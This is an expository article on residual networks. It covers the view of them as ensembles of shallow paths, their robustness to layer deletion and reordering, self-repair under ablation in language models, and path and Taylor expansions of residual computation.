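# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths, and their robustness to layer deletion

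## What residual connections, layer deletion and self-repair are

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its own input and passes on the sum. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the design in this form in 2015, for image recognition, and nearly all large language models now use it. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that one can often remove a whole layer from a trained residual network with very little loss in performance. They proposed the ensemble view as an explanation, which is that a residual network behaves like a collection of many shallower networks that depend little on one another. Language models tolerate similar damage, but researchers have also seen later components in these models change their output when an earlier one is removed, in a way that makes up for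 part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it is not obvious that the ensemble view explains it.

### Residual connections

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers (its input activations) into another. Typically it multiplies the input by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In a plain network, the next layer receives only the result, y = f(x). A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives y = x + f(x). The layer then modifies x instead of replacing it.

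The function f usually contains more than one weight matrix (two or three in the 2015 networks), but people loosely call the whole of f a "layer", "block" or "module", which can make layer counts confusing. For example, the 110-layer image network that Veit and colleagues studied has 54 such modules.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addressed a problem with training deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even on the training images, which rules out overfitting. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution or any other as good. He, Zhang and colleagues guessed that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to leave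 its input alone. A residual layer, which outputs x + f(x), can do so easily by pushing f(x) towards zero.

Their test on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, supports using residual connections, whether or not the proposed explanation for the problem is right. A plain 34-layer network got its first guess wrong on 28.54% of images, against 27.94% for a plain 18-layer network. With residual connections, the 34-layer network did better, at 25.03% against 27.88%. The connections added no weights, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain. Why plain networks get stuck remained unclear. The usual explanation was vanishing gradients, in which the error signal used in training shrinks toward zero as it passes back through many layers. He and colleagues thought this unlikely because they had measured healthy gradients in their plain networks.

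They also measured the size of each layer's output. Layers in residual networks generally had smaller outputs than layers in plain ones, and the deeper the residual network, the smaller the outputs. Each layer in a very deep residual network therefore changes the signal only a little, which suggests why removing one might do little harm.

*mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the residual connection as ubiquitous after a decade and proposes a variant with several parallel sums in place of one. Such variants matter for interpretability research because most of its methods assume a single sum, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out.

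Layer deletion means removing f from a trained network while keeping the residual connection, so that y = x + f(x) becomes y = x. The next layer still gets an input of the right size, and if f(x) was small, that input is close to the one it got in training. A plain network has no residual connection, so removing f leaves only f's own input to pass on. The next layer never received that input in training.

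### Transformers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (its embedding), and then keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

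Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. The second is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network of neurons that processes each position by itself. Both add their results to the stream:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is itself a sum over heads, so one can break the stream down further, to single heads or even single neurons. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the MLP's input includes what the attention heads of the same layer have just added, while in the Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments like these, the attention heads and the MLP take the same input. To delete a layer, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, remove its attention heads and MLP together,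 so the stream passes to the next layer unchanged.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and rescaling the results to sum to one. Raising a token's logit by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 1.65.

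A normalization layer rescales activations to a standard size before they reach the next layer or the output. RMSNorm divides the activation vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. Both compute the divisor from the residual stream separately for each input. If the divisor is held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, one from each component. Otherwise, removing a component also changes the divisor, which rescales the contributions of all the remaining components. Image networks mostly use batch normalization, whose divisors are constant after training, so removing a component does not cause this rescaling.

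### What an ordinary ensemble is

An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained models. The most common kind is the deep ensemble. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes training several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order, and then averaging the probabilities they assign. In the experiments that established the method, five networks were clearly better than one, and using more than ten helped little. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an ensemble of six residual networks, whose top five guesses missed the right answer on 3.57% of test images. Their best single network missed it on 4.49%, though on a different set of images.

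Ensembles lose accuracy smoothly as members are removed. Removing one network from an ensemble of ten barely changes the average prediction, partly because no member uses another's output, so the remaining nine produce the same outputs as before. In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which an ensemble's loss follows a power law in the number of members.

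A residual network is trained once, as a whole, and its later layers take the earlier layers' outputs as input, so it is not an ensemble in this sense. Veit and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that residual networks behave like ensembles. Their evidence is the smooth curve, which is suggestive but could have other causes. A single network in which every layer makes a small correction might also degrade smoothly as layers are deleted.

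### Ablation

Deleting a layer is a form of ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of a component, such as a layer, attention head or neuron, during a run and observes what changes. The choice of replacement affects the results more than one might expect.

Suppose one entry of a head's output stays between 4 and 6 on every text the model sees. During training, later layers have adjusted to a value of about 5. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both the variation and the constant 5. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over many inputs, 5, and removes only the variation. Resample ablation uses the head's output on some other text, say 4.3, which is a value the head actually produces. Zero is not a specially neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, so some of the harm from zero ablation may come from the unusual replacement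 value rather than the loss of useful information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual activations. However, both methods preserve information common to all the inputs, so they cannot show that it matters.

Resampling also lets the researcher choose what to remove. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" disturbs what the model has computed about the landmark but preserves the information that the sentence is English and concerns a place. A single swap gives a noisy result, however. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, averages the effects of swaps from 15 other prompts. This differs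 from mean ablation, which measures the effect of swapping in the average activation.

Layer deletion is zero ablation of a whole layer. Like other zero ablations, it removes the constant part of the output along with the part that varies with the input. A network that breaks when a layer is deleted may therefore have needed only the constant part.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

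A component's output can influence the next token directly, through the residual stream to the logits, and indirectly, through later components that use it as input.

The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the token in question, with all other components and the final divisor held at their values from the intact run. Because the stream is a sum, computing this takes one multiplication by the unembedding. The total effect is the full change in the logit when one ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. An early head may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because many later heads use its output.

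One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect. The component's own contribution is gone, and whatever relied on it might break as well. In practice the total effect is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

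In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. They replace its output with one from an unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that logit, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else responded, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount made up by a later component or the final normalization.

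Self-repair can be negative under the same formula. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda regard as later components breaking. Self-repair can also exceed the direct effect, in which case the model does better on that token without the head.

The formula measures how much of the lost effect is recovered, but not how. One way is through a backup head, an attention head that contributes little normally and much more once another head is ablated. McGrath and colleagues' Hydra effect is the same behaviour in whole attention layers. The effect can also seem to recover without any component taking over. Rushing and Nanda imagine a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. If the first is ablated, the second may have nothing left to oppose. In that case the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair.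 Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the second component a counterweight and argue that apparent self-repair generally comes from the loss of opposition that was already there.

### Measuring the damage

Experiments on deletion report their results in several units:

- Accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer is right; error is the rest.
- Perplexity scores a language model on real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens.
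- KL divergence compares the whole probability distribution of the damaged model with that of the intact one. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, with p from the intact model and q from the damaged one, and it is zero only if the two are identical.
- Agreement on the top token is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first, whether or not it is right.

A layer can look dispensable by one measure and not by another. If an intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model with that layer deleted gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the top token is unchanged but the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats.

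### Three ways to survive a deletion

A network may survive the loss of a part because the part mattered little. In that case, the part's direct and total effects are both small, and the only thing left to explain is why training gave it so small a role.

A model can also keep its accuracy after an ablation because other parts already did the same work, which is how an ordinary ensemble is robust. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the correct token, which leads its nearest rival by 5. Ablating one head cuts the lead to 2. The top token stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the logit falls by the full 3, so there is no self-repair.

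Deleting a layer may also have little effect on the output because other parts of the network changed in response. In that case the layer's direct effect is large but its total effect is small, and the difference must come from something downstream. This could be a backup head, a component that no longer has the layer's output to cancel, or a change in the divisor of the final normalization.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so if the layer is deleted, the next layer still receives a working input.

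## Writing a residual network as a sum over paths

The ensemble view rests on a piece of algebra. Let y₀ be the input to the first layer and yᵢ the running sum after layer i, so that yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). For a network of three layers, Veit and colleagues write out the last layer and substitute backwards until only y₀ remains:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

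They call the last line the unraveled view. It describes the same computation as before, so all copies of f₁ share the same weights, as do all copies of f₂. The input y₀ now appears eight times, each time as the start of a different path. The y₀ at the front of the line skips every layer. The first y₀ inside f₃ goes through layer 3 only. The last y₀ is inside f₁, which is inside f₂, which is inside f₃, so it goes through all three layers.

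Each layer can be entered or skipped, so a residual network with n layers has 2ⁿ paths. The image network with 54 layers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. A plain three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), in which y₀ appears once. A plain network can also be unraveled neuron by neuron, but Veit and colleagues point out that all its paths then have the same length. Paths through a residual network range from 0 to n layers.

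### Path lengths and the effect of a deletion

A path of length x enters x of the n layers. There are C(n, x) = n!/(x!(n−x)!) ways to choose them, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. With 54 layers, one path enters all of them, 54 paths enter exactly one, and the average length is 27. More than 95% of the paths enter between 19 and 35 layers.

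Deleting a layer breaks every path that enters it, which is half of them. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. (Veit and colleagues put it at roughly one in a million, which looks like a slip.) Most of the broken paths are long, because a long path is more likely to need one of the missing layers. A path of length x survives d deletions only if all x of its layers are among the n − d that remain. The share of length-x paths that survive is therefore

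C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For n = 54, d = 10 and x = 5, this is 1,086,008 / 3,162,510, or about 34%. The same calculation for other lengths in the 54-layer network gives:

| Path length | 1 layer deleted | 10 layers deleted | 20 layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.035% | 0.0000003% |

Veit and colleagues use the path count to explain why their network lost little accuracy after up to ten deletions but a lot by twenty. They had found that nearly all the gradient reaching the input came along paths of 5 to 17 layers. A fair number of the shorter ones survive ten deletions, but hardly any of length 17 do. The explanation also assumes that each surviving path still contributes what it did before, and the path count gives no reason to expect that.

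### When the output really is a sum over paths

Suppose every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, so that fᵢ(y) = Aᵢy. Two layers then give

(I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀ = y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₂A₁y₀

The output is exactly the sum of four terms, one for each path. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form for linear networks, which has one term for every subset of the layers. In a linear network, each path makes its own measurable contribution to the output. In the four-path example, deleting layer 1 removes the two terms that contain A₁ and leaves the other two unchanged.

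Real layers are nonlinear, and for a nonlinear function f(a + b) is generally not f(a) + f(b), so the terms for separate paths may not add up to the network's output. Suppose a residual network carries a single number and has two layers. Layer 1 multiplies its input by −½, and layer 2 leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the input is 2, layer 1 adds −1, which makes the running sum 1. Layer 2 then adds 1, and the output is 2. If the four paths are computed separately, skipping both layers gives 2, layer 1 alone gives −1, layer 2 alone gives 2, and layer 1 followed by layer 2 gives zero, because layer 2 receives −1. These terms add up to 3 instead of 2. They also give the wrong effect for deleting layer 1, which raises the real output from 2 to 4 but raises the sum of the path terms only from 3 to 4.

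*The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mistakenly proposed writing a whole transformer as a sum of feedforward paths and describing a circuit as a few of those terms. Joseph Miller replied that the expansion fails even for one transformer layer, because applying an MLP to the sum of the attention output and the input is not the same as applying it to each and adding the results. The post's author added a note conceding that the maths was wrong, and asked what the point of the unraveled view was if the output is not a sum of separate paths. Miller answered that the view could be true without being useful, but that researchers had used it by intervening on particular paths to see which ones matter for a behaviour.

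Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured how far off the naive sum is in trained image networks. They ran a ResNet-18, which has eight layers in the sense used here, on 10,000 ImageNet images with each of the 256 possible combinations of layers switched on or off. Adding up the 256 outputs gave scores about 79 times too large. Averaging them corrected the size but not the direction, and the top category matched the full network's on only 0.6% of images, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. This test differs slightly from adding up paths, since a network with k layers switched on contains 2ᵏ paths, but it does show that the full network's output is not a sum or an average of the outputs of its shallower versions.

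Two exact sums are still available. The final running sum is always the input plus the output of every layer:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

This sum holds however nonlinear the layers are, but it has only n + 1 terms (55 for the 54-layer network), and each term depends on all the layers before it. Chen and colleagues stress that the exponentially many additive paths are in the gradient, not the forward computation.

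The gradient of a residual network with n layers does split into 2ⁿ terms, for the same reason a linear network does. The derivative of a chain of layers is the product of their derivatives, which for three layers is (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁), where Jᵢ is the derivative matrix of layer i at the input it actually receives. Expanding this gives one product of matrices per path. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, sorted these products by the number of layers they pass through in a 48-layer network with random initial weights, and found that the short ones accounted for most of the size of the derivative. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) applies the same expansion to a transformer layer. A small change v in the residual stream becomes v + Av + Mv + MAv, where A and M are the derivatives of the attention heads and the MLP.

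The exact sum for the gradient describes only small changes to one particular input. Deleting a layer is not a small change unless the layer's output was already small, so the sum does not tell us what the deletion will do.

### Intervening on a single path

A path in a nonlinear network can still have a precise meaning, as something one can interfere with. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give every path its own copy of the input. For two layers the network becomes

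f₂(f₁(x₃) + x₂) + f₁(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test whether the path through both layers matters, one changes x₃ to some other input and leaves x₀, x₁ and x₂ as they were.

The effects of such changes are not additive either. In the one-number network above, setting x₃ to zero raises the output from 2 to 3. Setting x₂ to zero, which interferes with the path through layer 2 alone, lowers it from 2 to 1. If the effects were additive, doing both would leave the output at 2, but it gives 1. This is because the two paths meet inside layer 2, where the effect of one depends on the other.

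Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They looked at induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and A has just appeared again, such a head raises the score of B. The usual account involves three short routes into the head, one for each kind of input that an attention head takes. To test each route, they kept it intact and fed the head's other paths for that kind of input from unrelated text. This explained between 49% and 64% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, depending on the route. Applying all three restrictions together explained 28%. Adding paths in which first-layer heads attend to the token they are already on raised this to 49%. The usual account apparently left out many paths that each had a small effect.

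### Repairing the expansion with derivatives

We can get something close to a sum over paths by making the term for the path through both layers the amount by which layer 1's output changes layer 2's output, instead of layer 2 applied to layer 1's output. For a small change, this amount is approximately the derivative of layer 2 times layer 1's output. In the one-number network, layer 2 has slope 1 at the input 2, so the term is 1 × (−1) = −1 instead of 0. The four terms are now 2, −1, 2 and −1, which add up to the correct output, 2.

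Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, prove a general version, which they call the Residual Expansion Theorem. They multiply each layer's output by a constant λ, so that a layer computes z + λFᵢ(z). For n layers with input z, the final running sum is

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms of order λ³ and higher

where F′ⱼ(z) is the matrix of derivatives of layer j at z. The proof adds one layer at a time. The new layer receives the expansion so far, and its own Taylor series around z supplies the new terms.

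The term without λ is the input z itself, so if the encoder and decoder are linear (up to a constant), this part of the network is a linear model. The terms in λ are the n layers, each applied directly to z. With λ = 1/n, this part is an average of n one-layer models, which is the closest the expansion comes to an ordinary ensemble. There is one term in λ² for each pair of an earlier layer i and a later layer j, and it measures how layer i's output shifts layer j's. Dherin and Munn point out that this is different from running layer i and then layer j.

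From third order on, some terms no longer correspond to paths. The terms that do are chains, in which layer i shifts layer j and layer j shifts layer k. Others contain the second derivative of layer k, which multiplies the outputs of two earlier layers together. These are not paths in the unraveled view, where each path runs in a single line from input to output. This is why Dherin and Munn give C(n, k) only as a lower bound on the number of terms at order k.

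The theorem describes what happens as λ becomes small, but ordinary networks have λ = 1, where nothing guarantees that the leftover terms are small. It also relies on derivatives, so a function with a corner can break it. If layer 1 in the one-number network multiplied by −1.5 instead, the running sum after it would be −1, layer 2 would output zero, and the true output would be −1. The expansion would give 2 − 3 + 2 − 3 = −2, because it uses layer 2's slope at 2, which differs from its slope below zero.

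### How the number of terms grows, and why researchers scale the layers down

With 100 layers there are 100 terms of order one, 4,950 of order two, and at least 161,700 of order three. If the terms of every order had size 1 and pointed the same way, their sum would be near 2¹⁰⁰. Dherin and Munn consider this growth the basic reason very deep residual networks blow up without normalization layers. A small λ counteracts the growth because it multiplies each term of order k by λᵏ. With λ = 1/n for n layers, the roughly nᵏ/k! terms of order k add up to at most about 1/k!, and the whole sum stays below e ≈ 2.72.

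They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks of different depths. Their test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Scale λ and normalization | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 1, without normalization | 85.2 | did not train | did not train |
| 1/n, without normalization | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| 1/√n, without normalization | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

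Scaling by 1/n makes deep networks trainable without normalization, but scaling by 1/√n gives better accuracy, especially at 1,000 layers. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the higher-order terms too much. With 1/√n and 100 layers, the sum could in the worst case reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, but only if all the terms point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, the sum of m terms of equal size grows like √m rather than m, and 1/√n is enough to keep every order bounded.

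This fits a result in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion and Fermanian, 2022). If the layers start with independent random weights, 1/√n is the only scaling that avoids both exploding outputs and a network that just copies its input. Scaling by 1/n works when the weights are initially correlated from one layer to the next, so that the layers' updates point in similar directions.

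Most large language models use neither. Everett lists several, including Llama and DeepSeek models, that keep λ = 1 and rely on normalization. Most current transformers normalize the input to each attention or MLP block but not the stream itself. At initialization the stream then grows with depth while each block adds an update of fixed size, so later layers change the stream proportionally less, much as if λ were smaller for them. Everett argues that this makes deep layers behave more like an ensemble of separate layers and build on each other less effectively. That analysis covers feedforward blocks with random weights, so it does not show how training affects this balance.

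### How much the higher-order terms matter in trained networks

If the first-order terms dominated in a trained network, one could ignore the interactions between layers and treat the network as close to a sum of n separate contributions. Yan and colleagues measured this with a Möbius decomposition, which needs no derivatives. For every set of layers, they run the network with only those layers switched on, then subtract the contributions of all its smaller subsets. In the one-number network, the output with no layers on is 2. Layer 1 alone changes it by −1, and layer 2 alone changes it by +2. The output with both layers on is 2, but the separate changes would give 3, so the interaction between the layers is −1. The output with no layers on, the separate changes, and the interactions always add up exactly to the full output.

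They then summed the squared sizes of the interactions separately for single layers, pairs, triples and so on. In the trained ResNet-18, the largest total came from sets of five of the eight layers, while single layers, pairs and triples together made up only about 14% of the sum. In a ResNet-34, the largest total came from sets of ten of the sixteen layers. Bigger sets had smaller totals only because there are fewer of them. The average interaction kept growing with the size of the set and was largest for all the layers together. Shrinking every layer's output after training increased the share from small sets, as the theory predicts, but it also changed the network's predictions. The ResNet-18 kept its original top prediction on 73% of images at λ = 0.8 and on 5% at λ = 0.5. The low-order terms therefore dominate only at values of λ where this network no longer works.

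These results are evidence against a low-order picture, but probably weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Interaction terms of opposite sign can cancel, so a term with a large squared size does not necessarily contribute a large share of the output, as Yan and colleagues warn. The terms are also computed from networks with most of their layers removed, whose behaviour may have little relation to that of the intact network. The networks tested had only eight or sixteen layers. Individual layers change the signal less in deeper networks, which should favour the low-order terms, but the method needs 2ⁿ runs per image for n layers, which is infeasible for 54 layers.

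### Jet expansions and boosting

Two other lines of work also write a residual network as a sum. One uses jets, which are Taylor series cut off after some number of terms and treated as functions. Chen and colleagues apply jets layer by layer and obtain 2ⁿ input-to-output paths plus a computable remainder. When several contributions enter a nonlinear layer together, they expand the layer around each contribution separately and combine the results using weights that sum to one. In the one-number network, the simplest version replaces f₂(2 − 1) with w·f₂(2) + (1 − w)·f₂(−1) = 2w, which is exact when w = ½ and leaves a remainder otherwise.

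The share of the output assigned to each path therefore depends partly on a choice of weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and present jet expansions as ways to rewrite a network rather than as approximations that improve with more terms. They found that the expansions' scores were often close in direction to the real ones for GPT-type models, and used the expansions to identify which word pairs a language model favours without running it on any text.

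Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, start from boosting, which builds a strong classifier by adding up weak ones, each trained with extra attention to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. They attach a linear classifier to the running sum after every layer and define a layer's "weak classifier" as the difference between the (rescaled) scores after it and before it. When these differences are added together, everything cancels except the last score, which is the network's output. The same cancellation would happen with any sequence of scores, so we learn little about residual networks from the identity alone. Huang and colleagues add a training method that builds the network one layer at a time, and they prove that its training error falls exponentially with depth if every layer improves slightly on the previous one.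 Ordinary training instead adjusts all layers at once. They also say that a residual network is not a naive ensemble.

### How far the word "ensemble" fits

The number of paths overstates how many members such an ensemble could have. The 2⁵⁴ paths run through only 54 sets of weights, and two random paths of length 27 share 13.5 layers on average. The members of a deep ensemble share no weights, which is much of the reason their errors differ and averaging helps. In a residual network, a mistake in one layer can affect half of the paths.

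In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the combined output, so a path may be useless as a classifier on its own but still valuable as a correction to other paths. Averaging the 256 versions of the ResNet-18, as one would average the members of a deep ensemble, did not reproduce the network's output.

Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, the paths feed into one another. Layer 54 receives whatever the previous 53 layers have added, so deleting one of them can change what all the later layers do. A comment in *The residual expansion* thread suggested that this interaction, rather than independence, might explain redundancy in transformers. The interaction could either offset the damage from a deletion or add to it. In the one-number network, deleting layer 1 raises layer 2's output from 1 to 2, which adds to the damage.

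Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the ensemble view does not explain how a layer can keep working when a deletion changes its input. They propose that successive layers refine the same set of features instead of building new ones. An early layer gives a rough estimate that is right on average, and later layers make it more precise. If so, each layer's output should average about zero over many images. They tested a 50-layer ImageNet network on 5,000 images and found that the running estimates in the first three of its four stages were close to the final values on average, with less spread after each layer. The last stage tended to underestimate. On this account, deleting a layer does little harm because its output averages about zero, so removing it barely changes the average estimate and gives the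 next layer a slightly noisier version of the input it expects.

Residual networks share a few properties with ensembles. Performance falls gradually as layers are removed, and each extra layer helps less as the network gets deeper. Errors may partly cancel between layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for such cancellation in language models. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers each turned the residual stream by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. In larger Pythia models with more layers, the angles were proportionally smaller, and the changes made by neighbouring layers had little correlation. This is roughly what one would expect if many layers each made a noisy attempt at the same task. Gradual refinement along a smooth route would instead make neighbouring changes point in similar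 directions.

They also fitted about 200 loss values reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as 1/depth, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. This is weaker evidence, because in their own small-scale experiments smooth refinement produced the same curve when training stopped early. The first and last layers do not fit the pattern, since they turn the stream by close to a right angle in networks of every depth. For the layers in between, averaging seems a reasonable description, but the average is over a few dozen layers, not an exponential number of paths.

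## Deleting and reordering layers in image networks

Veit and colleagues supported the ensemble view with algebra and with experiments in which they deleted and reordered layers in trained networks, then measured the error on test images without retraining.

### Deleting one block

The main experiments used a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so random guessing gives 90% error. The network's 54 blocks are the functions f₁ to f₅₄ of the path expansion. The comparison network was a 15-layer VGG, a plain design without residual connections. All its layers had 128 channels so that any one could be removed and the rest still connected. The ImageNet deletion experiments used a 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks. The residual networks had standard training, with no step (such as randomly dropping layers) that might have prepared them for deletions.

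Deleting any single layer of the VGG network raised its error to about 90%. Deleting a single block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few downsampling blocks, which reduce the image resolution and change the number of channels. Deleting one of those raised the error modestly. The ImageNet network behaved similarly.

Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by the number of paths, since deleting a layer breaks the VGG's only path but just half of the residual network's. A simpler explanation fits equally well. Each VGG layer builds a new set of features, so a channel in one layer has no particular relation to the same channel in the layer before, and after a deletion the next layer receives features it cannot use. A residual block adds to existing channels, which keep roughly the same meaning. This is close to Greff and colleagues' account, in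 which successive blocks refine the same features. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also cites the deletion results as strong support for the idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations.

### Deleting several blocks and shuffling them

When Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once, the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It rose from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% after ten deletions, and by twenty the loss of accuracy was severe. They describe the loss up to ten deletions as slight, which understates a tripling of the error rate, though the network still performed far better than chance.

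Veit and colleagues also shuffled the network by swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, the share of block pairs still in their original order minus the share whose order has reversed. It is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal. The error again rose smoothly as tau fell. They found this surprising, because shuffling puts high-level transformations before low-level ones and creates paths that never occurred in training.

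The shuffling was limited, though. As Greff and colleagues point out, blocks can only swap if their inputs and outputs have the same size, so each one stayed within its own stage, between two downsampling blocks. The network has three stages of 18 blocks, so even a completely random order within every stage would leave Kendall's tau at about 0.7 over the whole network.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens of text, have no such stages, so any layer fits in any position. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, divided the layers of DINOv2-B into a few consecutive phases according to how similar their representations were. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using one from a different phase made accuracy collapse. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, ran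 the 12 layers of ViT-B/16 in random order, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.61% to 0.13%, which is about chance. Vision transformers therefore seem to tolerate reordering only among nearby layers, as one would expect if neighbouring layers refine the same features.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Deleting a block is more likely to break a long path than a short one, so the effect should depend on which path lengths the network relies on. Veit and colleagues estimated these lengths from the gradient during training. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network, then picked k of the 54 blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the block itself at those k positions and only through the residual connection at the others, so the gradient that reached the input had travelled along a single path of length k. They took 1,000 measurements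 for each length.

The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with path length k. There are far more medium-length paths than short ones, so the average size at each length was multiplied by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. The paper calls these the effective paths.

A simple model reproduces these figures. If every block shrinks the gradient to a fraction r of its size, the total gradient from paths of length k is proportional to C(54, k)rᵏ. With r at about one quarter, the total peaks near 11 blocks, and more than 95% of it lies between 5 and 17. But multiplying the gradient size per path by the number of paths assumes that the gradients along different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, their sum would grow with the square root of the number of paths,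 and the total would peak at about three blocks for the same r. The range of 5 to 17 is therefore uncertain, although short paths dominate under either assumption.

To test whether training needs the long paths, Veit and colleagues retrained the network on short paths only. For each batch they used 23 of the 54 blocks, chosen at random, which gives an average path length of 11.5. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with full training, and the difference was not statistically significant. So training does not need the long paths. The finished network may still use them, since all 54 blocks run at test time.

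Dropping blocks at random during training, called stochastic depth, is also known to improve accuracy. In results collected by Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) in *Multi-Residual Networks*, a 110-layer network trained this way reached 5.25% error, against 6.37% for the best ordinary network of that depth. Losing the long paths may therefore have reduced the accuracy of Veit and colleagues' network, with the benefit of dropping blocks making up for the loss.

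Veit and colleagues also repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly drops blocks during training. It was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary network, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They took this as a sign that blocks in ordinary networks already depend little on one another. But single deletions had barely hurt the ordinary network, so there was little room for improvement, and deleting ten or twenty blocks at once would have made a better comparison.

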